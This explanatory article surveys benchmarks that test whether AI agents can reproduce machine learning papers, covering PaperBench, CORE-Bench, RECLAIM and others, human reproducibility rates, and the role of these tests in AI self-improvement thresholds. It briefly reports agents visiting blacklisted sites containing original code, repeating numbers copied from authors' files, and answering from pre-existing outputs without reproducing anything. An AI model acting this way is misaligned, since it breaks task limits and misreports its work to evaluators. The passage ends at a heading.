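# Paper replication tasks as a measure of machine learning research capability

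## What a paper replication task is

A paper replication task tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of a published machine learning paper by running experiments. The system receives the paper, sometimes with the authors' code and data. Machine learning suits such tests because its experiments are computer programs, so an AI system can install or write the code, train a model and measure its accuracy without a laboratory. Researchers group these tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in the same way, to compare systems and track their progress.

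The systems tested are agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line, files and a GPU (the kind of processor on which most machine learning runs), without a person directing each step. The program that supplies the model's tools, prompts and stopping rules is called the scaffold. Scores depend on both the model and the scaffold. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *PaperBench*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark of that name, that OpenAI's model o1 did much better when the scaffold was changed to stop it from ending a run early and to prompt it to work piece by piece.

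### One task from start to finish

SharpZO, a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, describes a way of adapting a vision-language model (a model that relates images to text) to a new job using only forward passes, which means running the model and looking at its outputs. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) turned the paper into a replication task in *RECLAIM*. Before any agent started, they set a single target of 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, after the model has seen sixteen labelled examples per class. The target comes from the configuration that takes the least compute among those in the paper that support its main claim. An agent succeeds if it reaches that accuracy, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself.

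The agent starts with the source text of the paper, its supplement, the target, and links to the artifacts (any code, data and trained model weights the authors released). It has to work out which settings produce the target number. It also installs the software, deals with the errors that come up, and requests GPUs from a shared cluster.

The agent has a budget in GPU-hours for this work. A GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, whether or not it is doing anything useful. The largest budget in RECLAIM is 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. An agent could use that as four days on one GPU or twelve hours on eight. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, the full budget costs $192.

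At the end, the agent writes a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it reproduced the result. A second language model then grades the run. It treats the report's claims as unverified and traces each number back to the logs and saved outputs. It can recompute the accuracy from those outputs but does not rerun the experiment.

PaperBench requires agents to rebuild a paper's experiments without the authors' code. They work in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the tester's other systems. In the original tests, they had one A10 GPU, which is much smaller than the H100, and a limit of twelve hours. Along with the paper, they get an addendum in which its authors clarify points that the text left open. Each agent submits a folder of code with a script that should regenerate every result. The testers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there, to distinguish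 results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed into a file. They allowed twelve hours for this step as well, but the agents' scripts ran for five and a half minutes on average. A language model then checks the code, the log and the outputs against a list of requirements that the agent never saw.

Both benchmarks are at risk of contamination. The model may have been trained on the paper's code or results, so the agent could be remembering an answer. Starace and colleagues note that the original code is online for almost all of the papers they use. They thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models of early 2025, but expected contamination to be a problem with later models. Salunkhe and colleagues see less risk for papers with no released code. For the other papers, they rely partly on the fact that their cluster seldom matches the original hardware and software,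 so a memorised set-up often fails to run.

### "Reproduce" and "replicate"

Scientists use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study of the same question with newly collected data. It cites Barba's 2018 review, which found that some fields treat the words as synonyms, some distinguish them as the National Academies does, and others swap the two meanings.

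Computer science was in the last group until 2020. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) attaches badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and from 2016 "replicated" meant that they had confirmed the result with the authors' own artifacts. In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). Since then, "Results Reproduced" has meant that an independent group used the authors' artifacts, and "Results Replicated" that it developed its own. ACM left the old badges unchanged, so the same word has opposite meanings on badges from 2019 and 2021.

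Machine learning papers still use "replicate" and "reproduce" inconsistently. *Position* (2026), a paper on the verifiability of machine learning research, uses "reproducibility" in ACM's current sense. In PaperBench, "replicate" means to rebuild a paper's results from scratch, and "reproduce" means to run the agent's finished submission on a fresh machine. The National Academies' definition of replicability doesn't fit the field well, because a researcher who writes new code for a published method will usually test it on the same public dataset, which neither repeats the old analysis nor collects new data.

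Rerunning means obtaining results by executing the authors' released code. Reimplementing means obtaining them with new code, written from the paper's description without using the authors' code. A paper replication task can call for either, and a result is reproduced when an attempt recovers it by a method the task allows.

### How often people succeed

An agent's failures are hard to interpret without some idea of how well human researchers do the same kind of work. The most cited figure for human reimplementation comes from *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, in which Raff (2019) reported on his own attempts to implement 255 papers, most of them for a software library he was writing. He excluded any paper whose released code he had looked at before he succeeded. He reproduced 162 of the 255, or 63.5%.

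A paper passed if Raff's code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and he read some claims generously. For example, when a paper reported a 700-fold speed-up, he accepted a 300-fold one because it was of the same order of magnitude. His success did not detectably depend on the year of publication or on whether the authors had released code, which he did not consult. He never succeeded with a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

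Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the 255 papers he tried to reproduce. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. *Position* describes this as a rise in reproducibility to 85% when the original authors help. That is a little too simple, because he was probably writing mostly about papers that were already giving him trouble. He reproduced 46% of those 50 papers, compared with 68% of the other 205. Raff also acknowledges that a reply may have made him try harder. Even so, the gap between papers with and without replies is wide enough to suggest that the authors often knew something necessary that they had not written down. Agents in replication tasks normally cannot write to anyone, and PaperBench's addendum is a partial substitute.

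Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think Raff's rate is probably too high because he chose papers that suited his library, many of them on related statistical methods, and practice on one could help with the next. Raff had looked for such a practice effect and found that his success did not vary with the year he first tried a paper. Their own study took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the thirty needed data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the other 22, using the authors' code where it existed and without asking the authors any questions.

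They reproduced six papers fully and five partly, failed on six, and got no result at all from five. The division by artifacts is what made the study well known:

| What the authors had released | Papers tried | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 |

Later work has used the rates of 86% and 33% in those rows. The rates are generous because one matching experiment was enough for a partial success, and the team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, so even a "full" success could rest on part of a paper. The samples are also very small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97% for six successes in seven, and from about 15% to 58% for five in fifteen. Rerunning released code is easier than reimplementing a paper, but it still often fails. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier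 studies that ran the released code and data of published work and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of it.

Whether matters have improved is harder to say, since nobody can try thousands of papers by hand. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and record what each one documented. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimated how many papers someone could reproduce, taking the two rates from Gundersen's study as constants:

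estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

For 2014 the shares were 11% and 57%, which gives 28%. For 2024 they were 64% and 27%, which gives 64%, and it is a coincidence that this equals the share with code and data. Papers on private data add nothing to the sum. Coakley and colleagues state that they inferred the rates from documentation and tested no papers. The evidence for the growth in shared code is solid, but the 64% estimate is much weaker because it extrapolates to 2024 papers from one team's results with 22 famous papers from a decade earlier, at 40 hours per paper.

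Some tasks in a benchmark may be impossible if its makers haven't first checked that someone can reproduce each result, so 100% is not the natural standard for judging agents' scores. The human studies are too small and too different from one another to show how many tasks are impossible.

### Why developers and evaluators use these tasks

Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks of three companies. In these policies, an AI developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and commits to safeguards once a model crosses one. PaperBench would measure "model autonomy" under OpenAI's framework, autonomous capabilities under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine learning research and development under Google DeepMind's framework. They reasoned that a model able to replicate recent research from scratch has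 much of what it needs to do open-ended research. Such models could speed up all kinds of research, including research on safety, but they could also speed up AI development until new systems arrive faster than people can assess their risks.

Less than two weeks after releasing the benchmark, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which split model autonomy into three parts and made one of them, AI self-improvement, a category the company tracks for every major model. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. The company must tighten its security when a model reaches High, and must halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate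 safeguards.

PaperBench moved to the new category, AI self-improvement, where OpenAI listed it in the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, its published report on the model's testing. For the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI listed a subset of ten papers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), none of that family's three models reached High in self-improvement. Google DeepMind also included machine learning research and development among the four initial risk domains of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in 2024 and kept it in the 2026 version. OpenAI defines its thresholds by the effect on research and attaches no benchmark score to them, so a replication result is one piece of evidence among several, and someone has to judge what it implies.

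Evaluators outside these companies have more practical reasons for using replication tasks. Reproducing a paper involves most of the steps of empirical research, as Salunkhe and colleagues point out, and the paper provides a published number to check the result against. Tests of original research have no such number, and developers of systems that write whole papers on their own have often had reviewers grade them. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a case in which language models gave a set of generated papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. Machine learning competitions give a clear score, but they reward any method that does well, so they don't test whether an agent can faithfully carry out a prescribed experiment. Researchers already rely on agents for this work. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments, while the researchers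 judge which results to trust.

The main benchmarks so far, together with one public challenge, are these:

- 2024: CORE-Bench, by Siegel and colleagues, on rerunning released code.
- April 2025: PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, on reimplementing 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).
- Published in 2026: EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues, in which agents get a research question, an outline of the method and starter code, but not the paper.
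- Published in 2026: AutoExperiment, by Kim and colleagues, in which agents work from code with some of its functions removed.
- 2026: the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, in which a language model judged the logbooks that agents kept.
- September 2026: RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues, on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference with whatever artifacts their authors released.

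## Rerunning released code versus rebuilding the experiments

A replication task tests different skills depending on whether the agent receives the authors' code. If it has working code, it must get old software running and find the right number in the output. If it has only the paper, it must understand the method, write the code and choose any settings the paper leaves out. By 2026 the best agents could rerun carefully chosen code almost without error. In a September 2026 test on papers with no released code, the best agent reproduced 15%, although the test did not include the strongest models.

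### Rerunning released code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests how well agents can rerun the released code from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish a paper's code and data together with the software needed to run them. The team kept papers whose code was in Python or R, ran in under 45 minutes from a simple command, and gave much the same results every time. They used 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them.

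Siegel and colleagues wrote questions about the output of each paper's code. One is "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10", and the answer to another is a correlation shown in a plot. An agent passes only if it gets every question about a paper right, and at least one question per paper is too open-ended to guess. The team ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of a further run should fall. Because these reference answers come from the code's output, an agent can pass even if the result reported in the paper is wrong. For the same reason, the team saw no need to include papers that nobody could reproduce.

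The same questions appear at three levels of difficulty, which differ in how much of the work the team has already done:

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | GPT-4o's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60% |
| Medium | The code, with a Dockerfile (a recipe for building the right software environment) and instructions | Run a Docker command, then find the answers | 58% |
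| Hard | The code and data, with the authors' README file | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers | 21% |

GPT-4o got these scores with CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team adapted in a few days from the general-purpose AutoGPT. GPT-4o solved 7% of the Hard tasks with AutoGPT itself.

At the Easy level, GPT-4o failed two in five tasks, although it only had to search the output of code that had already been run. It correctly answered 88% of the questions about text and 59% of those about figures. Its accuracy was only slightly lower when it also had to run a ready-made Docker command. Accuracy fell much more at the Hard level, where agents often tried repeatedly to install the same library until their budget ran out. Raising the limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

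SUPER, a benchmark by Bogin, Yang and colleagues (2024), tests similar work on less polished code. Its 45 main tasks use code from little-known papers on language processing. The median repository had 14 stars on GitHub, which suggests that few people used it. Many tasks also change the experiment, for example by requiring results on a dataset that the code was not written to load. To keep costs down, the tasks use small models and sometimes only ten training examples, and they run without a GPU.

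The best agent, again with GPT-4o, got 16.3% of the answers right. The team also had experts solve every task, then cut their solutions into 152 smaller problems, on which the agent scored 46.1%. It solved 73% of the problems that involved making GPU code run on a CPU and 54% of those about conflicting software versions, but only 27% of those about loading or changing data. Agents did best when a specific error message pointed to the fault and worst when they had to read through the repository to learn how it worked. They also often made up options for a script without checking which ones it accepted.

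### How agents solved CORE-Bench

Scores on CORE-Bench's Hard level rose slowly at first. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran newer models in the same CORE-Agent scaffold to compare them directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved 36% of the tasks, and GPT-5, from August, solved 27%. Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51%. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored only 42%.

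The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming, where it solved 78%. The leaderboard team corrected errors in the grading, which raised the score to 95%, and announced the result in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, 36 came from the change of scaffold and 17 from the corrected grading. According to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run cost $87 for the whole set, while the runs that scored 42% cost at least $153.

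Some of the grading errors came from the prediction intervals. If the team's three runs had given exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions were also ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings. These problems affected eight tasks. The team dropped a ninth task because a dataset the task needed was no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of these errors in 2024, when agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. The division into 36 and 17 points is approximate, because the team announced corrected grades only for the Claude Code run, and some of the corrections might also have raised the 42%.

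Changing the scaffold did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The leaderboard team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hold back stronger models.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, went through the logs of agents' runs and found errors in 15 of the 45 CORE-Bench Hard tasks. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer from files that were already there, without reproducing anything. The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Even after these changes, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39, and several GPT models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming,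 solved 38.

On the new version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code. The gap was about 8 points, or three tasks, compared with 36 points a few months earlier. It is unclear what narrowed it, because the tasks had changed and CORE-Agent had five hours for each one while Claude Code had 45 minutes. The scaffold still mattered a great deal for GPT-5.4, which solved 51% of the tasks in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI. GPT-5.1's accuracy differed by about 40% between two versions of Codex CLI. A CORE-Bench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact scaffold.

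Nadgir and colleagues also made an out-of-distribution set of 19 tasks unlike those in the original benchmark, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents, all GPT models in Codex CLI, scored between 84% and 100%, a difference of three tasks. This is good evidence that agents can rerun code from fields outside the original benchmark. However, the set is small, and the team removed its last five tasks after examining where Codex CLI agents had failed. Those tasks did contain errors, but checking only failed tasks for errors tends to raise scores.

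The logs also show that agents did better when they kept the released code. They succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, but 68% of the time when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. The gap was just as wide on the 26 papers where agents had tried both, so it probably wasn't because agents rewrote the code more often for harder papers.

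All of these results concern code that someone had already run successfully. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), by CORE-Bench's makers, notes that experts in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge failed to reproduce over a third of the papers even with the code and data. CORE-Bench excludes such papers, and it checks a few outputs per paper, whereas a real reproduction might need dozens.

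### Rebuilding from the paper alone

In PaperBench, by contrast, the agent has to write all the code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from ICML 2024, categories the conference reserves for a small share of accepted papers. Their selection covers 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, language models and probabilistic methods.

Agents may browse the web, download datasets and install standard libraries. They may not look at the paper's original code or at anyone else's replication of it, and each paper has a blacklist of sites. After the runs, a program searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

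The testers run a script called `reproduce.sh` on a fresh machine. It cannot rely on software that the agent installed by hand or on files left outside the submitted folder. An agent that submits no script can still earn credit for its code, but not for running experiments or matching the paper's numbers.

A PaperBench task is far more work than a CORE-Bench task. The agent has to reproduce all of a paper's main experiments, and the benchmark's 20 papers have 8,316 separate requirements in total. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert needs at least several days per paper. Even the original code would not get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs. A twelve-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper, excluding grading.

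PaperBench also has a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Code that looks right to a judge is therefore weak evidence that an agent can reproduce a paper's results.

The best agent averaged 21% on PaperBench in the main tests of April 2025. The difference from CORE-Bench can't be attributed entirely to the missing code, because PaperBench also covers more experiments per paper, uses longer runs and gives partial credit. A test that isolates the effect of the code has to use the same paper and vary only how much code the agent gets.

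### Removing part of the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, a set of tasks built from the code of four papers that other researchers had already replicated. Each task removes between one and five of 85 functions that the experiments depend on. These functions average 26 lines. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with all numerical results deleted. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and report results within 5% of those from the original code.

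Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. GPT-4o fell from 35.3% to 8.5%. With five functions missing, most models passed almost none of the tasks. Kim and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the work gets much harder as it approaches full reimplementation.

Much of the fall, however, comes from needing two correct functions instead of one. If Claude had a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, and the two were independent, it would get both right in 0.365 × 0.365 = 13.3% of cases. The measured 9.6% is nine tasks out of 94, and with so few tasks the difference from 13.3% could be chance. The results show that agents which often fail on one function will rarely finish a whole experiment, but not that each function becomes harder to write when others are missing.

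The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests of how agents used the paper are more useful. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 34.1% of the tasks without seeing the paper, almost the same as with it, because it could often infer what the function should do from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more when more functions were missing, and with four missing the agent solved none of the tasks without it. A task that leaves nearly all the code in place therefore tests programming more than understanding of a paper.

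Agents also depended on being able to run their code. Their first attempts crashed 69% of the time. When Kim and colleagues made GPT-4o follow a fixed series of steps, with no chance to debug, its pass rate on tasks with one function missing dropped from 35.3% to 8.3%.

### Working with whatever the authors released

In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues sort 100 papers into three tiers by what their authors released, without removing any code. Leaving the released code intact is closer to what a researcher faces. Among the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers whose artifacts they could fully check, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement.

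| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run or evaluate the released model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | No code, though the datasets are public | Write the method from the paper, then run it | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

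RECLAIM gives good evidence that agents do worse without code but little evidence that missing weights make the task harder, even though the three rates fall in roughly even steps. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell to 12% at Reimplement, the difference between Run and Reimplement is larger than chance would easily explain, but the difference between Run and Retrain is not statistically significant. The other three agents' rates at Run and Retrain were within nine points of each other.

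Each tier also contains different papers. Authors who release no code may work on different kinds of problems or describe their methods less clearly, and either could lower the rate in the Reimplement tier. AutoExperiment avoids this problem by using the same papers throughout, but it has only four.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the rates don't directly measure how the strongest models perform. They ran each agent only once per paper, so a lucky or unlucky run isn't averaged out, and they decline to rank agents whose scores are close.

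This makes it difficult to compare the Run tier with CORE-Bench. Agents have the code and data in both, yet the best agent reproduced 41% of papers at the Run tier and 100% in CORE-Bench. None of RECLAIM's four models appears in the CORE-Bench results, and weaker models probably account for some of the gap. The tasks also differ, because a RECLAIM agent must match the number in the paper and work out which settings produced it. Nobody has checked beforehand that the code runs on the agent's cluster. Five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures at the Run tier came from software packages that had no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors. Running a Claude or GPT model on the same 34 papers would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

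At the Retrain tier, stronger agents reached at least a partial result on many more papers than weaker ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 did so on 22 and 23 of the 33 papers, and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9. The share of papers that each agent fully reproduced varied much less, from 15% to 27%.

### Why the RECLAIM runs failed

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read each run and assign it one main outcome. The most common kinds of failure depended on whether the authors had released code:

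| What went wrong | Run and Retrain tiers (268 attempts) | Reimplement tier (132 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
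| Never started an experiment | 3 (1%) | 10 (8%) |
| Repeated a number found in the authors' files | 9 (3%) | 0 |

When agents without code failed, they had typically written the whole method, run it and accepted whatever came out. Agents that succeeded usually tested the part they had rebuilt against a number in the paper before using GPU time on it. Some agents that had the code made the same mistake. In 25 attempts at the Run and Retrain tiers, they rewrote a released method and never checked their version.

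Agents also made new kinds of errors when they used released files. At the Run tier, 18 of 136 attempts measured the wrong artifact, such as a trained model other than the one that produced the target result. The authors are partly to blame, because the released settings for seven papers contradict the paper. The two strongest agents measured the wrong artifact at least as often as the two weakest, but they were less likely to leave a rebuilt method unchecked.

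Near misses, in which an agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, were most common at the Retrain tier, with 37 of 132 attempts, compared with 24 of 136 at the Run tier. Training involves random choices, so two correct runs can end with different accuracies. No person has reproduced these papers on the same cluster, and Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of the near misses were the agents' fault. Across all tiers there were 76 near misses and 73 confirmed reproductions, so counting every near miss as a success would roughly double the number of successes.

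Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 used the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failures that the language model labelled. This comparison overstates the benefit of using the script, because roughly a third of the failures involved papers with no released code. It is still consistent with the CORE-Bench finding that agents do better when they repair existing code than when they replace it.

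Few agents ran out of GPU time. Together they used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available, or 18%, and the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget. In 48 attempts at the papers with the largest budget, agents used 6% of the available time and reproduced one result.

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing power is not what limits these agents. A larger budget would have changed little for agents that stopped so early, but the budgets may still have been too small for an agent that kept working, since the team had to estimate the computing needs of 80 of the 100 papers itself. Most of the models that Starace and colleagues tested on PaperBench also stopped early, because they treated either the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

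## Implementing a paper's new idea versus its standard parts

Most of the code behind a machine learning paper loads the data, trains the network, runs older methods for comparison (the baselines) and computes the metrics. A competent researcher could have written these standard parts before the paper came out. The novel contribution is whatever the paper claims as new, such as a training objective or a way of choosing examples. An agent can build all the standard parts, get the new idea wrong and still appear to have done much of the work.

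### An invented example

In a hypothetical paper about training image classifiers when many of the labels are wrong, the researchers notice that a network's prediction for a mislabelled image tends to change from one pass through the data to the next. Their method counts these changes and gives less weight in training to images with many changes. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training reaches 71% accuracy and the new method reaches 78%.

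An agent downloads the images, corrupts 40% of the labels, builds the right network and gets 71% accuracy with ordinary training. It then implements an older technique for the same problem instead of the paper's new method, giving less weight to images on which the network's error is large. The code runs, and accuracy rises to 75%.

Suppose the grader has ten equal requirements, six for the routine work and four for the new method. The agent scores 60% for the routine work without testing the paper's idea. Anyone who mistook its 75% result for a replication could also wrongly conclude that the paper's claims were exaggerated. Giving the new method more weight would lower the agent's score but would not correct that conclusion.

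### Tests that remove the new code

Three benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model can implement a paper's new idea when given the rest of the code. Each removes the part of a paper's released code that implements one of its algorithms and has a model rewrite it from the paper's description. ResearchCodeBench (Hua et al., 2025) covers machine learning in general, while SciReplicate-Bench (Xiang, Yan et al., 2025) and LMR-BENCH (Yan, Li et al., 2025) use papers on language processing. The functions removed in AutoExperiment, by contrast, need not contain anything new.

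| Benchmark | Size | Grading | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchCodeBench | 212 tasks from 20 papers | Tests run on the completed code | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 37.3% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | 100 tasks from 36 papers | Ten test cases, all of which must match the reference output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39% |
| LMR-Bench | 28 tasks from 23 papers | About three test cases, with separate ratings by a language model and by people | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, 42.9% each |

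These scores are now out of date, but how the models failed is still informative. Xiang and colleagues concluded that models understood the algorithms much better than they implemented them. To measure understanding, they had each model write a comment explaining every step of its code. GPT-4o then matched the comments to the steps in a reference version, and the score also reflected how the steps depended on one another. Without any tools, the models averaged 0.73 out of 1 on this measure, yet none passed more than 8% of the tasks.

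That gap exaggerates the difference between understanding an algorithm and implementing it. Without tools, the models could not see the rest of the repository, and about 80% of their programs had syntax errors. But they had the paper's description of the algorithm, so they could have earned credit for understanding by paraphrasing it. Once they had tools for searching the paper and the repository and for running code, the average for understanding rose to 0.79 and the average pass rate to 23.5%, which is still a large gap.

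The tools for working with code helped far more than those for reading the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 7% of the tasks without tools, 5% when it could only search the paper and its references, 32% when it could only search the repository and the web and run code, and 39% with all of these tools. When a test removes only the new part, a model still needs information about the standard parts around it to write code that fits them.

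Papers also leave out details that the code needs. Xiang and colleagues listed these details for every task, along with the few places where paper and code disagreed. Typical omissions were batch sizes, protection against division by zero, and rules for stopping early. These are not part of a paper's new idea, but any of them can change the output enough to fail a test. When three models were given the lists, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate rose from 22% to 47%. The other two models gained four and five points, which could be chance with 100 tasks.

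In LMR-Bench, Yan and colleagues attributed 43% of errors to incomplete understanding of the problem, 28% to fragile code, and 14% to failure to find definitions in other files. This seems to contradict Xiang and colleagues' findings, but the disagreement comes partly from how the two teams classify errors. When a model omits a stopping rule that the paper only implies, Yan and colleagues count it as poor understanding, whereas Xiang and colleagues would list the rule as missing from the paper. The two studies therefore don't show whether the models were weaker at understanding or at coding.

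The grading in LMR-Bench was also uncertain. GPT-4.1's functions passed the tests in 12 of the 28 tasks, but human reviewers called only nine completely correct, and the LLM judge (a language model that grades attempts) only two. Yan and colleagues think the judge favoured code that resembled the reference. Three test cases may be too few to catch a subtle mistake, so some of the 12 passes could be wrong.

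### Standard parts can be hard too

Results from *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to doubt that agents find the routine work easy. The team had agents write whole repositories for 30 papers from 2025 conferences, and broke the papers down into 1,491 specific claims about the implementation. GPT-5.5 checked each claim by reading the agents' code without running it. A claim scored 1 if the agent implemented it faithfully, 0 if the implementation was absent, and 0.25 if the agent replaced the core mechanism with a different approach, as it did in the invented example.

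The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301. All 12 combinations did best on numerical settings, then methods and formulas, and worst on datasets, baselines and metrics. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the size of each item. An agent can copy a learning rate from the paper and write a formula in a few lines, but a baseline is a whole component with many details to get right.

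An agent may therefore implement the idea correctly and still lack the experiment needed to test it. The low scores don't prove that agents were unable to write the standard parts, since an agent that stops early may leave out the baselines. The four models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Sonnet 4.6, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. In a check of 200 scores, people agreed with the judge about 87% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a method was incomplete or had been replaced by another, so the benchmark is least reliable on the error that matters most here.

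### FrontierCS 2: beating the authors

In *FrontierCS 2*, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deleted the main contribution from a paper's repository and asked agents to write code that beats the original. The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. Nine tasks are in machine learning and six are in the software systems that support it. One task is an original code-breaking challenge, and the other 47 come from the code of 44 papers.

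In one task, the agent works on SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, the step that relates each part of the video to the others. SVG-EAR computes attention exactly for the blocks where an estimate would be worst, and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the code that does this but left the functions declared, so the rest of the program still calls them. The agent has five hours to fill them in, without internet access. It can submit versions as it goes and gets back a score on development examples. At the end it picks one version, which the testers run on examples the agent has never seen.

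The agent's code passes only if, on every video clip, it takes at most 0.96 times as long as the paper's code and stays within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. The paper's own code would fail because the time limit is 4% below its running time.

Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half, and there were 16 tasks that none of them passed. Most runs that beat the authors' code on overall score still failed because they fell short on at least one metric or test dataset.

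Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the public leaderboard had grown to 20 models by early December. Opus 5.5 was still first, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had each passed 26 tasks, more than half. Argon had passed fewer than half in the paper, and Faisal does not explain the change. Argon's provider had refused two of its original runs, but passing both would not have brought it to 26. Each agent attempted each task only once in the paper's evaluation, so small differences between agents mean little.

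### Why beating the authors is not the same as being faithful to them

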